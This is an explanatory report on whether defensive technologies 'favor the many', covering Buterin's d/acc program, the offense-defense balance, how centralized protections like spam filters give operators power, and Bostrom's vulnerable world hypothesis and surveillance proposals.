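# Centralized AI defenses and the test of whether a defense favors the many

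## What the test asks and where it comes from

Air filters and contact-tracing systems can both reduce the number of people each patient infects in a pandemic. A filter takes virus out of a room before the next person breathes it in. It works for any school, shop or household that buys one and plugs it in, and it keeps no record of who was in the room. A state can also build a system that records whom everybody meets, so that officials know whom to send home within minutes of a positive test. That system works only while a central office can see everyone's contacts, which also lets the office see who met a journalist or went to a demonstration. Should both count as "defensive" technologies?

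The word matters because a movement, backed by some investors, now wants to speed up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Its best-known version is d/acc, a program that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in late 2023. Buterin wants technologies that make defending easier relative to attacking without handing more power to a central authority. The air filter easily meets both conditions. The contact-tracking system probably makes defense easier, but it fails the second condition because it runs through a central office. Much of the protection that AI makes possible works like the tracking system, with one operator watching or filtering what a great many people do in order to stop a few of them.

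### Attack, defense and the order of inventions

Buterin's test builds on an older idea, the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. The first writers on the subject used the term for how easily one army could take another country's territory. Later writers extended it to other kinds of conflict, especially computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI. Harms become rarer and milder as the balance moves toward defense, and more common and severe as it moves toward offense. These definitions don't cover who runs the defense, so putting air filters in every classroom and having a ministry map everyone's contacts can move the balance by the same amount.

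If the balance can move, people can try to move it on purpose. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that bans would not hold, because in a world of many independent powers somebody will build a commercially valuable technology anyway, and with something like a self-replicating weapon a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology that would mean working on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons for as long as possible.

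Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, connects the strategy to Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is even roughly right, what people can still choose is mostly the order in which those capabilities arrive. Sandberg gives the example of long sea voyages, which had no obvious need to come before vaccines. He says the opposite order would have spared the Americas their great epidemics. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, divide helpful inventions into defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant, while a substitute replaces it.

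In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists surveillance, intelligence augmentation and information technology among the inventions that reduce a wide range of risks, and calls for pursuing them as vigorously as possible. In a footnote, he concedes that dictators could use surveillance too, and recommends the writer David Brin's remedy of two-way transparency, in which citizens also watch the agencies that watch them. On Bostrom's account, then, the contact-tracking system is a candidate for acceleration, with a caveat that Buterin turned into a condition.

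### d/acc and its two conditions

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it was a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued for building technology with far fewer reservations. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration and echoes e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. The "d" stands for several words, among them defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin names differential technology development as a root of the idea and cites the Oxford researchers' paper on it. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay on both approaches, points out that Buterin leans further than Bostrom toward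 speeding up defense and away from slowing offense.

The 2023 essay divides defense into four fields. Two concern the physical world: large-scale defense, which includes resilient infrastructure as well as armies, and defense against disease. The other two concern information, and they differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Buterin uses "cyber defense" for protection against attacks where agreement is easy, such as emptying a stranger's digital wallet, and "info defense" for cases where it is hard, such as posting a disputed claim. This matters for centralized systems because an operator who filters disputed claims also has to decide who counts as an attacker.

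The follow-up essay *d/acc* (January 2025) states the whole program most clearly. Buterin wants people to build technologies that tip the balance toward defense without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". This report's shorthand for the condition about power is that a technology must favor the many, meaning that it protects people broadly without giving a few more power over them.

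The favors-the-many criterion can be read as related to the technical criterion, not just as a political preference added to it. The 2023 essay uses "attack" broadly, for doing things to people that go against their interests and that they feel the need to react to. Governments and companies can attack people in this sense, as can viruses and hackers. On that reading, the tracking system shifts two balances. It strengthens everyone against the disease, but it also strengthens the operator against everyone, and describing the system as defensive accounts for only the first effect.

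The criterion allows some monitoring. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Buterin recommended looking for unusual pathogens in wastewater and for clusters of illness in public social media posts, provided that the tools are open source and available to anyone. Hobbyists and international bodies could then take part, and no single government could hide an outbreak. The same measurement could pass or fail the test depending on who can make it and who can suppress the result. Buterin also describes centralized control as a spectrum, which makes the criterion a matter of degree. The word "more" in his formula therefore needs a baseline. Contact tracking gives the state more power than doing nothing would, but possibly less than confining a whole city to its homes. Defenders of such systems usually compare them with confinement, while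 critics compare them with doing nothing.

The criterion also has a drawback, which Buterin's own numbers help illustrate. The interview describes a plague with a basic reproduction number of 18, meaning that each patient infects 18 others when nobody is immune. Filters or ultraviolet light in indoor spaces might bring that down to nine or lower without anybody changing their behavior. An outbreak shrinks only when the number falls below one, so from nine, other measures would have to prevent more than eight of every nine remaining infections. The 2025 essay imagines a milder pandemic in 2042, which ends because 60 percent of people put on a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive. If those people drop out of the chain of transmission completely, 40 percent of transmission is left, so filtering must already have brought the number below 2.5 for the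 outbreak to shrink. Starting from nine, the same cooperation would leave the number at 3.6, and the epidemic would keep growing.

Buterin's answer to the worst case includes vaccines within days or weeks, so the calculation does not refute him. But it shows how much has to go right, and a health ministry waiting for those vaccines would have a reason to want the tracking system. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis starts from gaps like this. It holds that, at some level of technology, only far stronger policing and global governance can prevent devastation.

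Some work that uses the term "defensive acceleration" does not adopt the favors-the-many criterion. On surveillance, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is closer to Bostrom in 2002 than to Buterin. It discusses surveillance under the heading of defensive acceleration, as something that may prevent harm once many people have access to advanced AI, and treats how to design it with little risk of abuse as an open research question.

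### Mountains and steppe

Buterin sees an "inherent tie" between the two conditions. He argues that when attack is easy, people live under constant threat from whoever is most aggressive. Either the fighting continues until the strongest rules, or someone offers protection and uses that role to hold power permanently. A small or loosely governed community can survive without such a protector if defense is easy, so it can safely be open. He concludes that someone who wants free government should want a world in which defense is easy, and that technology can make it easy in the many places where geography does not.

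Switzerland is the main example. It leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin credits its survival partly to skilled politics and largely to its mountains. Another example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described societies that lived outside the reach of states. The counterexample is the Eurasian steppe, open country where, Buterin said in the interview, the mindset was to conquer or be conquered. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers, in which water protects maritime powers as mountains protect Switzerland.

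A second strand of the argument, which doesn't depend on geography, is that good defenses leave less reason to coerce people. Buterin writes that the more secure computers are, the less reason there is to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, and the faster vaccines arrive, the less reason there is to go after people for spreading disease. This seems the stronger strand, because one can check it case by case.

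Buterin's mountain examples are weak evidence, since he picked a handful of places because they fit his argument. A fair test would also include defensible places ruled by despots. Ethiopia's highlands helped it stay independent for centuries under emperors. The sea protected parliamentary government in Britain, while the British navy helped it conquer territory abroad. Sandberg mentions an older case, the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of how to defend cities. This may be the earliest attempt to speed up defensive technology for the public good, but the Mohists were committed to an authoritarian social order. Easy defense can help both free and unfree communities survive.

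Formal theory partly supports the argument. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a modest arsenal deters it. But as the balance shifts toward offense, their welfare first falls and then rises. So if offense has a large advantage, a small improvement in defense could make the states worse off before further improvement made them better off. And the model measures the welfare of states, not the freedom of the people in them.

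The Swiss example is also hard to apply to centralized defenses because nobody controls the Alps, so nobody can switch them off or turn them against the Swiss. At most, the example supports protection that nobody controls, and it offers no guidance on protection that somebody controls. Buterin half acknowledges this when he says that he wants defense like Switzerland's and Zomia's, unlike the lords and castles of feudalism. A castle is an almost purely defensive technology, but it made its owner master of the surrounding villages. If easy defense led to free government on its own, the castle would have too. The favors-the-many criterion therefore needs its own justification.

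The idea that some tools suit free societies and others suit despots is much older than d/acc. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, like tanks and bombers, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, like muskets and rifles. He expected exceptions, and his rule concerns cheap weapons rather than easy defense, because a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" by letting them attack. He wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, or might have plunged the world back into barbarism. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the critic Lewis Mumford drew a broader distinction between system-centered technology, which is immensely powerful but unstable, and small-scale technology, which is weaker but durable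 and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer using it. He argued that modern systems offer a "magnificent bribe" by sharing their goods widely on condition that people take what the system provides and ask for nothing else. A defense can similarly cover everybody and still leave them no say in it, so broad coverage alone does not satisfy the favors-the-many criterion.

### Where classification gets hard

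Buterin concedes that nobody will sort technologies into offensive, defensive and neutral without mistakes. Nuclear weapons favor offense, while he counts nuclear power as neutral and good for human flourishing. A technology may also play different roles over different timescales. He compares this difficulty to disputes over whether high taxes reduce "freedom" or security from poverty increases it. People don't give up on freedom because of such disputes, and in his view ambiguity at the edges is a chance to understand the principle better.

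That is a fair defense of the principle, but with AI some of the central cases are unclear too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the same software that finds flaws for a company to repair can find them for an intruder. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and argues that whether an AI technology is offensive or defensive depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, not on anything intrinsic to the technology. If so, classifying a contact-tracking program requires knowing who holds the data and what stops them from using it for something else, which the code alone can't show.

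A technology does not become protective just because its makers intend it to be. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that innovation alone can readily give defenders the upper hand. People will also claim the "defensive" label because it is worth having. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had some sympathy with the worry that developers who simply want to go faster will call their own work defensive. He had seen something similar in Ethereum, where he would publish a post calling a goal good and people would then describe whatever they were already doing as furthering it.

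## How a protective system gives its operator power

It is easy to call a system defensive, so it helps to look at what the system lets its operator do. A centralized defense is protection that works only if one party, or a few, can observe, judge or block the actions of many others. Its operator is the state, company or institution that runs it. Running one requires somebody to collect data, set the rule for what counts as a threat, judge individual cases, enforce the result, and decide who may opt out or appeal.

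*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls spam filters a "canonical example" of centralization helping defense. The blogger Carlos Fenollosa calls email an oligopoly and accuses the few companies that control it of using spam as an excuse to shut out everybody else. Both can be right, because the steps that make the filter work also give the provider power over other people's mail.

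### Five steps between sender and reader

To filter mail, a provider's software needs the text of each message, the address and network it came from, and some sign of what recipients thought of it, such as whether they reported it as spam. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google's filter is stronger because the company uses large amounts of user data to improve it. The same kind of data can show who is looking for another job or has started writing to a divorce lawyer. A nosy employee or a police force with a broad warrant could misuse it without changing the filter. Buterin writes in *d/acc* that people will often share information only if they are confident that it will be used for just one application. Users of a mail service have little way to check how else their data is used.

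The operator sets the rule, so it decides what counts as a threat. Nearly everyone agrees that a forged bank notice is spam, but people disagree about fundraising appeals, sales offers from small firms, and newsletters that the reader signed up for and forgot. A provider that also sells advertising has a commercial interest in how the filter sorts these messages. It also has a legitimate reason to keep the rule secret, because spammers could study a published filter to learn what it misses. Brundage and colleagues point out that attackers can do the same with antivirus software by buying it and comparing its updates. But secrecy also prevents honest senders from checking the rule.

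Even a detailed rule leaves borderline messages for the operator to judge. The operator can treat one sender strictly and another leniently without changing the rule, and outsiders who see only what happens to their own messages will struggle to prove it. Mistakes can also keep affecting the same people without anybody intending it. Buterin gave 80,000 Hours the example of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Visitors run into them when they use a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from, or when they live in a country that the rich world considers "sketchy". He said that this includes big parts of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

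An email provider can enforce its verdict on a message because it controls the inbox. It can move the message to the junk folder, refuse it, or block everything from a network address that attackers have used. This gives the provider power even over people who were never its customers. Someone who runs an independent mail server can't reach a large provider's users if the provider blocks that server, even when those users want the mail. Fenollosa says that the big providers do this to everyone but each other, so anyone building a service on email has to pay an approved company to send it. Fenollosa also thinks they do it deliberately, which is harder to establish than the effect. A provider that didn't want to harm its competitors would still distrust small, unfamiliar servers, because spammers use them too.

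Appeals determine whether anyone can correct these problems. A recipient can search the junk folder or switch providers, but a blocked sender can do neither, which Fenollosa describes as "No recourse." An operator that controls exemptions can also sell them or grant them to friends. If it hears no appeals, it learns little about its own mistakes, because recipients rarely notice the absence of a message they never knew about.

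### Function creep and capture

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond the purpose that justified it. It often happens with good intentions. A provider that scans mail for spam can scan it for fraud, then for illegal images, then for false claims about an election. Each extension takes little extra work because the provider already has the data and the means to block messages, and each looks small next to what the system already does.

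A protective system is captured when whoever controls it uses it for their own ends, against the people it should protect. A mail provider captures its own spam filter when it buries a rival's messages, and a government captures the filter when it orders the provider to hide opposition newsletters. Function creep makes capture more rewarding, because a broader system can do more for whoever takes it over, but capture can happen without it, as when somebody quietly changes what the filter counts as "spam".

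Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a global pause in AI development would require powerful international institutions, because they would have to stop companies and countries from building something worth trillions of dollars. Once those institutions exist, he said, many people will try to seize them for partisan ends they already had. A ban on superintelligence might expand to cover genetically engineering people to be more intelligent, which Buterin supports and many others oppose. If he is right, the good intentions of a system's founders offer little assurance, because the system's usefulness will attract people who had no part in founding it.

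Buterin also gave the best counterexample to function creep. Countries built quite intrusive systems to control nuclear weapons, and those systems have stayed tightly confined to that purpose. He attributed this partly to luck, since nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are easy to define clearly. The equipment probably matters too. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* lists adaptability, meaning how easily people can modify or repurpose a system, among the factors that determine whether AI mostly protects or mostly harms. A radiation detector is useful for little besides detecting radiation, but people could repurpose a spam filter to search email for any topic. Function creep therefore seems most likely when a system's purpose is vague and its tools are general, as is the case for many AI defenses.

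### What pooling buys

One argument for accepting these risks is that a centralized defense has more data to work with. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages to users of 10,000 small mail servers, 100 to each server, and one recipient in 500 reports the message. About four servers in five would receive no reports. A single provider serving all the recipients would have 50 reports after roughly 25,000 messages and could block the other 975,000.

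Pooling also spreads the cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to keep improving one filter for many people than to have every user build or install one. Pooling also covers people who would not protect themselves. Brundage and colleagues write that most users remain vulnerable even to simple attacks, despite years of warnings. Small businesses and poorly resourced states also struggle to defend themselves. All of these groups need protection that is built into widely used products or costs very little. Brundage and colleagues expect cheap protection to come mostly from technology giants, which increases lock-in and concentrates data and power, or from nonprofits such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox shows that central development doesn't require central operation, since Mozilla writes the browser but each user runs a copy.

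There is some evidence that central filtering worked. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, a mailing-list post, a former member of Gmail's abuse team recalls that by about mid-2010 the team had made spammers' older techniques unprofitable. Some spammers switched to breaking into accounts on an industrial scale with stolen passwords and sending spam to the owners' contacts, so Google set up another team to stop the break-ins. The filter had pushed attackers toward the mail that people trust most, which gave Google a good reason to extend its defenses beyond the messages.

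Good filtering also drew people to the large providers. In a mailing-list exchange that Dukhovni (2022) quotes, Wendy Grossman says that the vast majority of the technical people she knows gave up their own mail servers years ago, when Gmail's spam filtering got good. More users bring more data, which improves the filter and attracts more users. As the provider grows, its blocks cut a sender off from more people. Levine (2024), in *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email?*, observes that only systems with a central point of control seem able to deal with spam, and finds this "not encouraging". *The Death of Decentralized Email* recounts that Jonathan Postel published email's basic protocol in 1982. The protocol is still open to anyone, but an independent sender now needs the large providers' cooperation to reach most readers. A filter that protects hundreds of millions of people can therefore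 also help create an oligopoly.

It is uncertain how much of the oligopoly the filter caused. The evidence consists of recollections and complaints from people who know mail systems well, and free storage and convenience would have drawn customers to large providers anyway. Grossman blames growing complexity in general, which makes people want someone else to do the hard parts. Dukhovni replies that running a server has become much easier because ready-made packages leave the owner to supply little more than hardware and power. These packages remove the work of installation but don't make large providers accept the server's mail. The online essay *rethinking email* says that anti-spam measures push email toward centralization and still work badly, especially for people outside the big providers.

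A distributed remedy for spam would be to charge for sending email. Brundage and colleagues mention early proposals for what amounted to a tax on each email, which would be trivial for ordinary users but ruinous for spammers. Levine thinks this would cause far worse problems than spam does, because the system would be handling real money.

### When the local detector wins

More information about a system doesn't always make an attack on it easier to detect. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) shows this for networks of linked physical systems, such as power grids. In the decentralized arrangement, each subsystem's detector has information about how that subsystem behaves but not about what its neighbors are sending it. An alarm from any local detector counts as an alarm for the whole network.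 The centralized detector has information about how all the parts affect one another. Both arrangements use the same measurements, and either can outperform the other, depending on the system and the attack.

The reason is how the detectors tell an attack from noise. Each one removes the effects of unknowns, such as the system's starting state. It then scales what is left by the usual amount of noise, adds up the squares, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Each quantity in the sum adds noise, so a longer sum needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. A central detector adds up more quantities, so if an attack disturbs only a few of them, the noise in the rest can hide it. The central detector could avoid this if it were given the attack's form in advance, but in this problem neither detector is.

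Suppose ten subsystems contribute two quantities each, and the centralized and decentralized arrangements both raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that an attack has a strength of 15 on the paper's scale, which measures the energy of the attack signal relative to the noise. If the attack hits a single subsystem, the decentralized arrangement catches it about 79 percent of the time and the centralized one about 61 percent. If the attacker spreads the same strength evenly over all ten subsystems, the centralized rate stays at about 61 percent and the decentralized rate falls to about 32 percent. The example leaves out any extra signal that the central detector gets from knowing how the subsystems interact, which would help it in both cases. A local detector also can't notice an attack that looks just like ordinary influence from a neighbor.

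Email doesn't meet the paper's assumptions, which include linear behavior and bell-shaped noise, so the numbers don't carry over, though the pattern plausibly does. Bulk spam is spread thinly over many people, which favors pooling. A forged invoice that imitates one company's usual supplier may look ordinary among billions of messages but odd when software compares it only with that company's mail. Anguluri and colleagues mention another advantage of local detection, that subsystems don't have to disclose private information about themselves.

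### Separate defenders and shared failures

When everyone has to arrange their own defense, they can end up spending too little on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this problem among financial firms whose AI agents can pass harm on to one another. Each firm pays for its own prevention, but other firms get part of the benefit. The shortfall in spending grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread. For example, suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $100,000 and cost other firms $300,000. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $20,000 a year. The firm would save only $10,000 a year on average, so it doesn't buy the safeguard, even though all the firms together would save an average of $40,000 a year.

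The claim that individuals won't do enough to protect themselves is a good argument for rules or subsidies, but a weaker one for a central operator. A law can require every firm to install a safeguard without letting anyone watch the firms' traffic. People who defend centralized systems sometimes go straight from this claim to the conclusion that one party should protect everyone, without considering these alternatives.

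The same work also describes the risk of everyone relying on one system. If all the agents run on the same AI model, a fault in that model affects them all at once, and adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk. For example, suppose 1,000 firms use separate spam filters, each of which fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On an average day ten firms are exposed, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If they all switch to one filter that fails on one day in 1,000, average exposure falls to a tenth of what it was, but about once every three years all 1,000 firms are exposed together. If their staff can handle failures at about ten firms a day but not at all 1,000 at once, the shared filter could be more dangerous even though it fails less often.

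In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the worst-case danger rises with the number of agents when the attacker's gain grows with that number but the resources needed for the attack do not. Dividing the agents into separate groups slows the spread of harm from one to the next, but dealing with a fault they all share requires preventing it or reducing their common dependence. The model's numbers are illustrative and nobody has yet fitted it to data from real deployments, so it shows how the danger arises but not how large it is. For mail filters, it suggests using several good ones that don't share the same weaknesses.

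### Four graded questions

Control comes in degrees, so the test of whether a defense favors the many works better as a set of questions than as a pass or fail. The questions are whom the system protects, who can refuse it, who can change its rules, and what happens if the operator turns hostile. The table shows how three familiar protections rate.

| | Large provider's spam filter | Vaccine, once injected | Face-recognition network |
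|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Strong: nearly all users, including careless ones | Strong: the recipient, and others if it reduces transmission | Mixed: whomever the operator chooses to protect |
| Who can refuse it? | Mixed: readers can leave, outside senders can't | Strong if voluntary, weak under a mandate | Weak: nobody who uses the street |
| Who can change the rule? | Weak: the provider alone, often in secret | Strong: nobody can reprogram a dose already given | Weak: whoever edits the watch list |
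| What if the operator turns hostile? | Mixed: it can read and hide mail, but users can move | Strong: it can withhold later doses, but not remove immunity | Weak: it can track its opponents |

The vaccine does well on the test because its manufacturer has no control over the protection once someone is vaccinated. It would do worse if the test counted the whole supply chain. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some vaccine technology is so complicated that only two or three places can make it, and he hopes for nasal vaccines that villages could produce themselves. In *d/acc*, he blames coercive vaccine mandates during Covid for a political backlash that may last for decades. A vaccination requirement with a central database of certificates is itself a centralized defense, even if the vaccine is not.

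Face recognition does worst on the question about hostility. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let a protest take place, use cameras and AI to identify who took part and who led it, and visit those people days or months later. The same system may also catch murderers, and a resident who trusts the government might rate it higher on the first question. But it can find protesters just as well, and people in the crowd cannot opt out.

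Adding up the grades would be misleading, because a bad answer to the last question can undo a good answer to the first. If a system that protects everybody later has a hostile operator, that operator has power over everybody unless people can leave or somebody else can overrule it. Discussing military technology, Buterin said he is very skeptical of picking one player and trusting it to stay both good and dominant, and the same doubt applies here. A system with low grades may still be worth having if the threat is bad enough, but the people under it then rely on the operator's good behavior.

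The grades also depend on where the system runs. A spam filter on the reader's own computer would do better on every question except the first, since the reader could inspect it, adjust it or switch it off. But it would lose the pooled reports, and most of the 10,000 small servers in the earlier example never received even one report. To keep both control and pooled reports, people would have to share reports without handing over the power to read and block mail, which depends partly on technical design.

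## The argument that only central oversight can stop catastrophic attacks

The case for central oversight is strongest where a single missed attack could kill millions of people. By contrast, a spam filter that misses one bad message in a hundred is still worth having, because no single message does much harm. Bostrom made this case most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would protect a civilization from a technology that let ordinary people cause mass destruction, and finds that most of the familiar remedies would fail.

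### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If somebody draws one, nobody can put it back, because people can't un-invent things.

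His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he had persuaded the American government to shut down university physics, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Physicists in other countries would have found the answer anyway.

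After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using paid informants, raids on homes and execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight one another with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Surveillance thus appears in his story before he argues for it, as something terrified governments improvise too late.

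### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion of the eight billion people now alive), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

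The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
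- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Illustration | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | Preventive policing in every country |
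| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Global governance |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause devastation by accident | More caution before anyone uses it |

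The strangelets in the last row come from an imagined physics experiment that unexpectedly turns all the ordinary matter on Earth into something else. Mass surveillance would not prevent that and would do little to prevent a nuclear first strike, so the argument for it rests mainly on Type-1.

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

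### Why the milder remedies fall short

Stopping all technological development would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favor giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. Giving up a line of research in this way only works when somebody can foresee the danger.

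Bostrom also still supports differential technology development, the strategy he named in 2002. But changing the order of inventions can't help for long if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage even once technology has advanced about as far as it can go. He suspects that no technology may be able to protect against nuclear weapons. His argument differs from Buterin's d/acc program, which relies on people finding defenses that make attacks fail, because the vulnerable world hypothesis allows for attacks against which no such defense exists.

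Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilization only if the number needed to devastate it lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about three-tenths of a tenfold step, and there are almost four tenfold steps between a million deaths and eight billion, so halving the residual would prevent devastation in roughly 8 percent of cases. Motives matter more in the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen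 them.

Each of the remaining remedies fails against some black balls. Deterrence doesn't work on people who accept the punishment in advance. Controls on materials have worked fairly well for plutonium but would be hopeless for glass. Keeping a discovery secret doesn't stop other people from making it themselves.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks that some Type-1 threats would require both. A germ released in one country could kill people in all the others, so a single country without the necessary controls would endanger everyone. He compares a state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. In the worst case, the argument would justify imposing mass surveillance on a well-governed democracy that had considered it and voted against it.

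### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of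 ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people that is $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim holds as long as world output exceeds $112 trillion. He adds that the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That saving depends on using the system against burglars as well as mass murderers, while the argument from catastrophic risk covers only mass murderers. The financial case for the Panopticon therefore includes function creep from the start.

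Bostrom thinks it would probably be too late to start building the system once a black ball appears. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to kill huge numbers of people. Governments might then have only days or even hours to act, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. He also doesn't trust governments to hurry. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved trillions of dollars, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

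He suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that a standby system would already carry some of the dangers of an active one, since whoever came to power could turn it on, but he thinks requiring several independent parties to approve each use might reduce that risk. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, which is plausible given what governments do in his story about glass and batteries.

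### How reliable the policing would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He gives no data, so the figure is only a starting point for working out how effective the police would have to be. Among eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them attempts one attack and the police stop 99.9 percent, eight attacks succeed.

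Whether civilization could survive eight attacks depends on how many people each one kills. If each kills a million, eight million die, which is horrifying but far below the threshold of 1.2 billion. If each kills a billion, two attacks are enough to cross it. The table shows how the required reliability rises with the damage per attack, assuming 8,000 attempts and no overlap between victims.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks that would devastate civilization | Share of attempts that the police must stop |
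|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | Just over 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | Just over 98.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | Just over 99.85% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 99.99% (all but one) |
| Everyone | 1 | 100% |

The last row is much harder to achieve than the others. Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance of getting past the police. If the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts on average, their chance of stopping all 8,000 is about one in 3,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 on average.

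The table also shows that the distributed defenses d/acc favors can replace some surveillance, provided that they work against the weapon in question. If vaccines, filters and shelters cut the deaths from each attack from 100 million to 10 million, the police could miss ten times as many attempts. Reducing the number of capable attackers helps too. If only one in a thousand members of the residual had the skill to act, there would be eight attempts. Even if the police stopped none of them, at 100 million deaths each they would kill 800 million people, which is still below the threshold.

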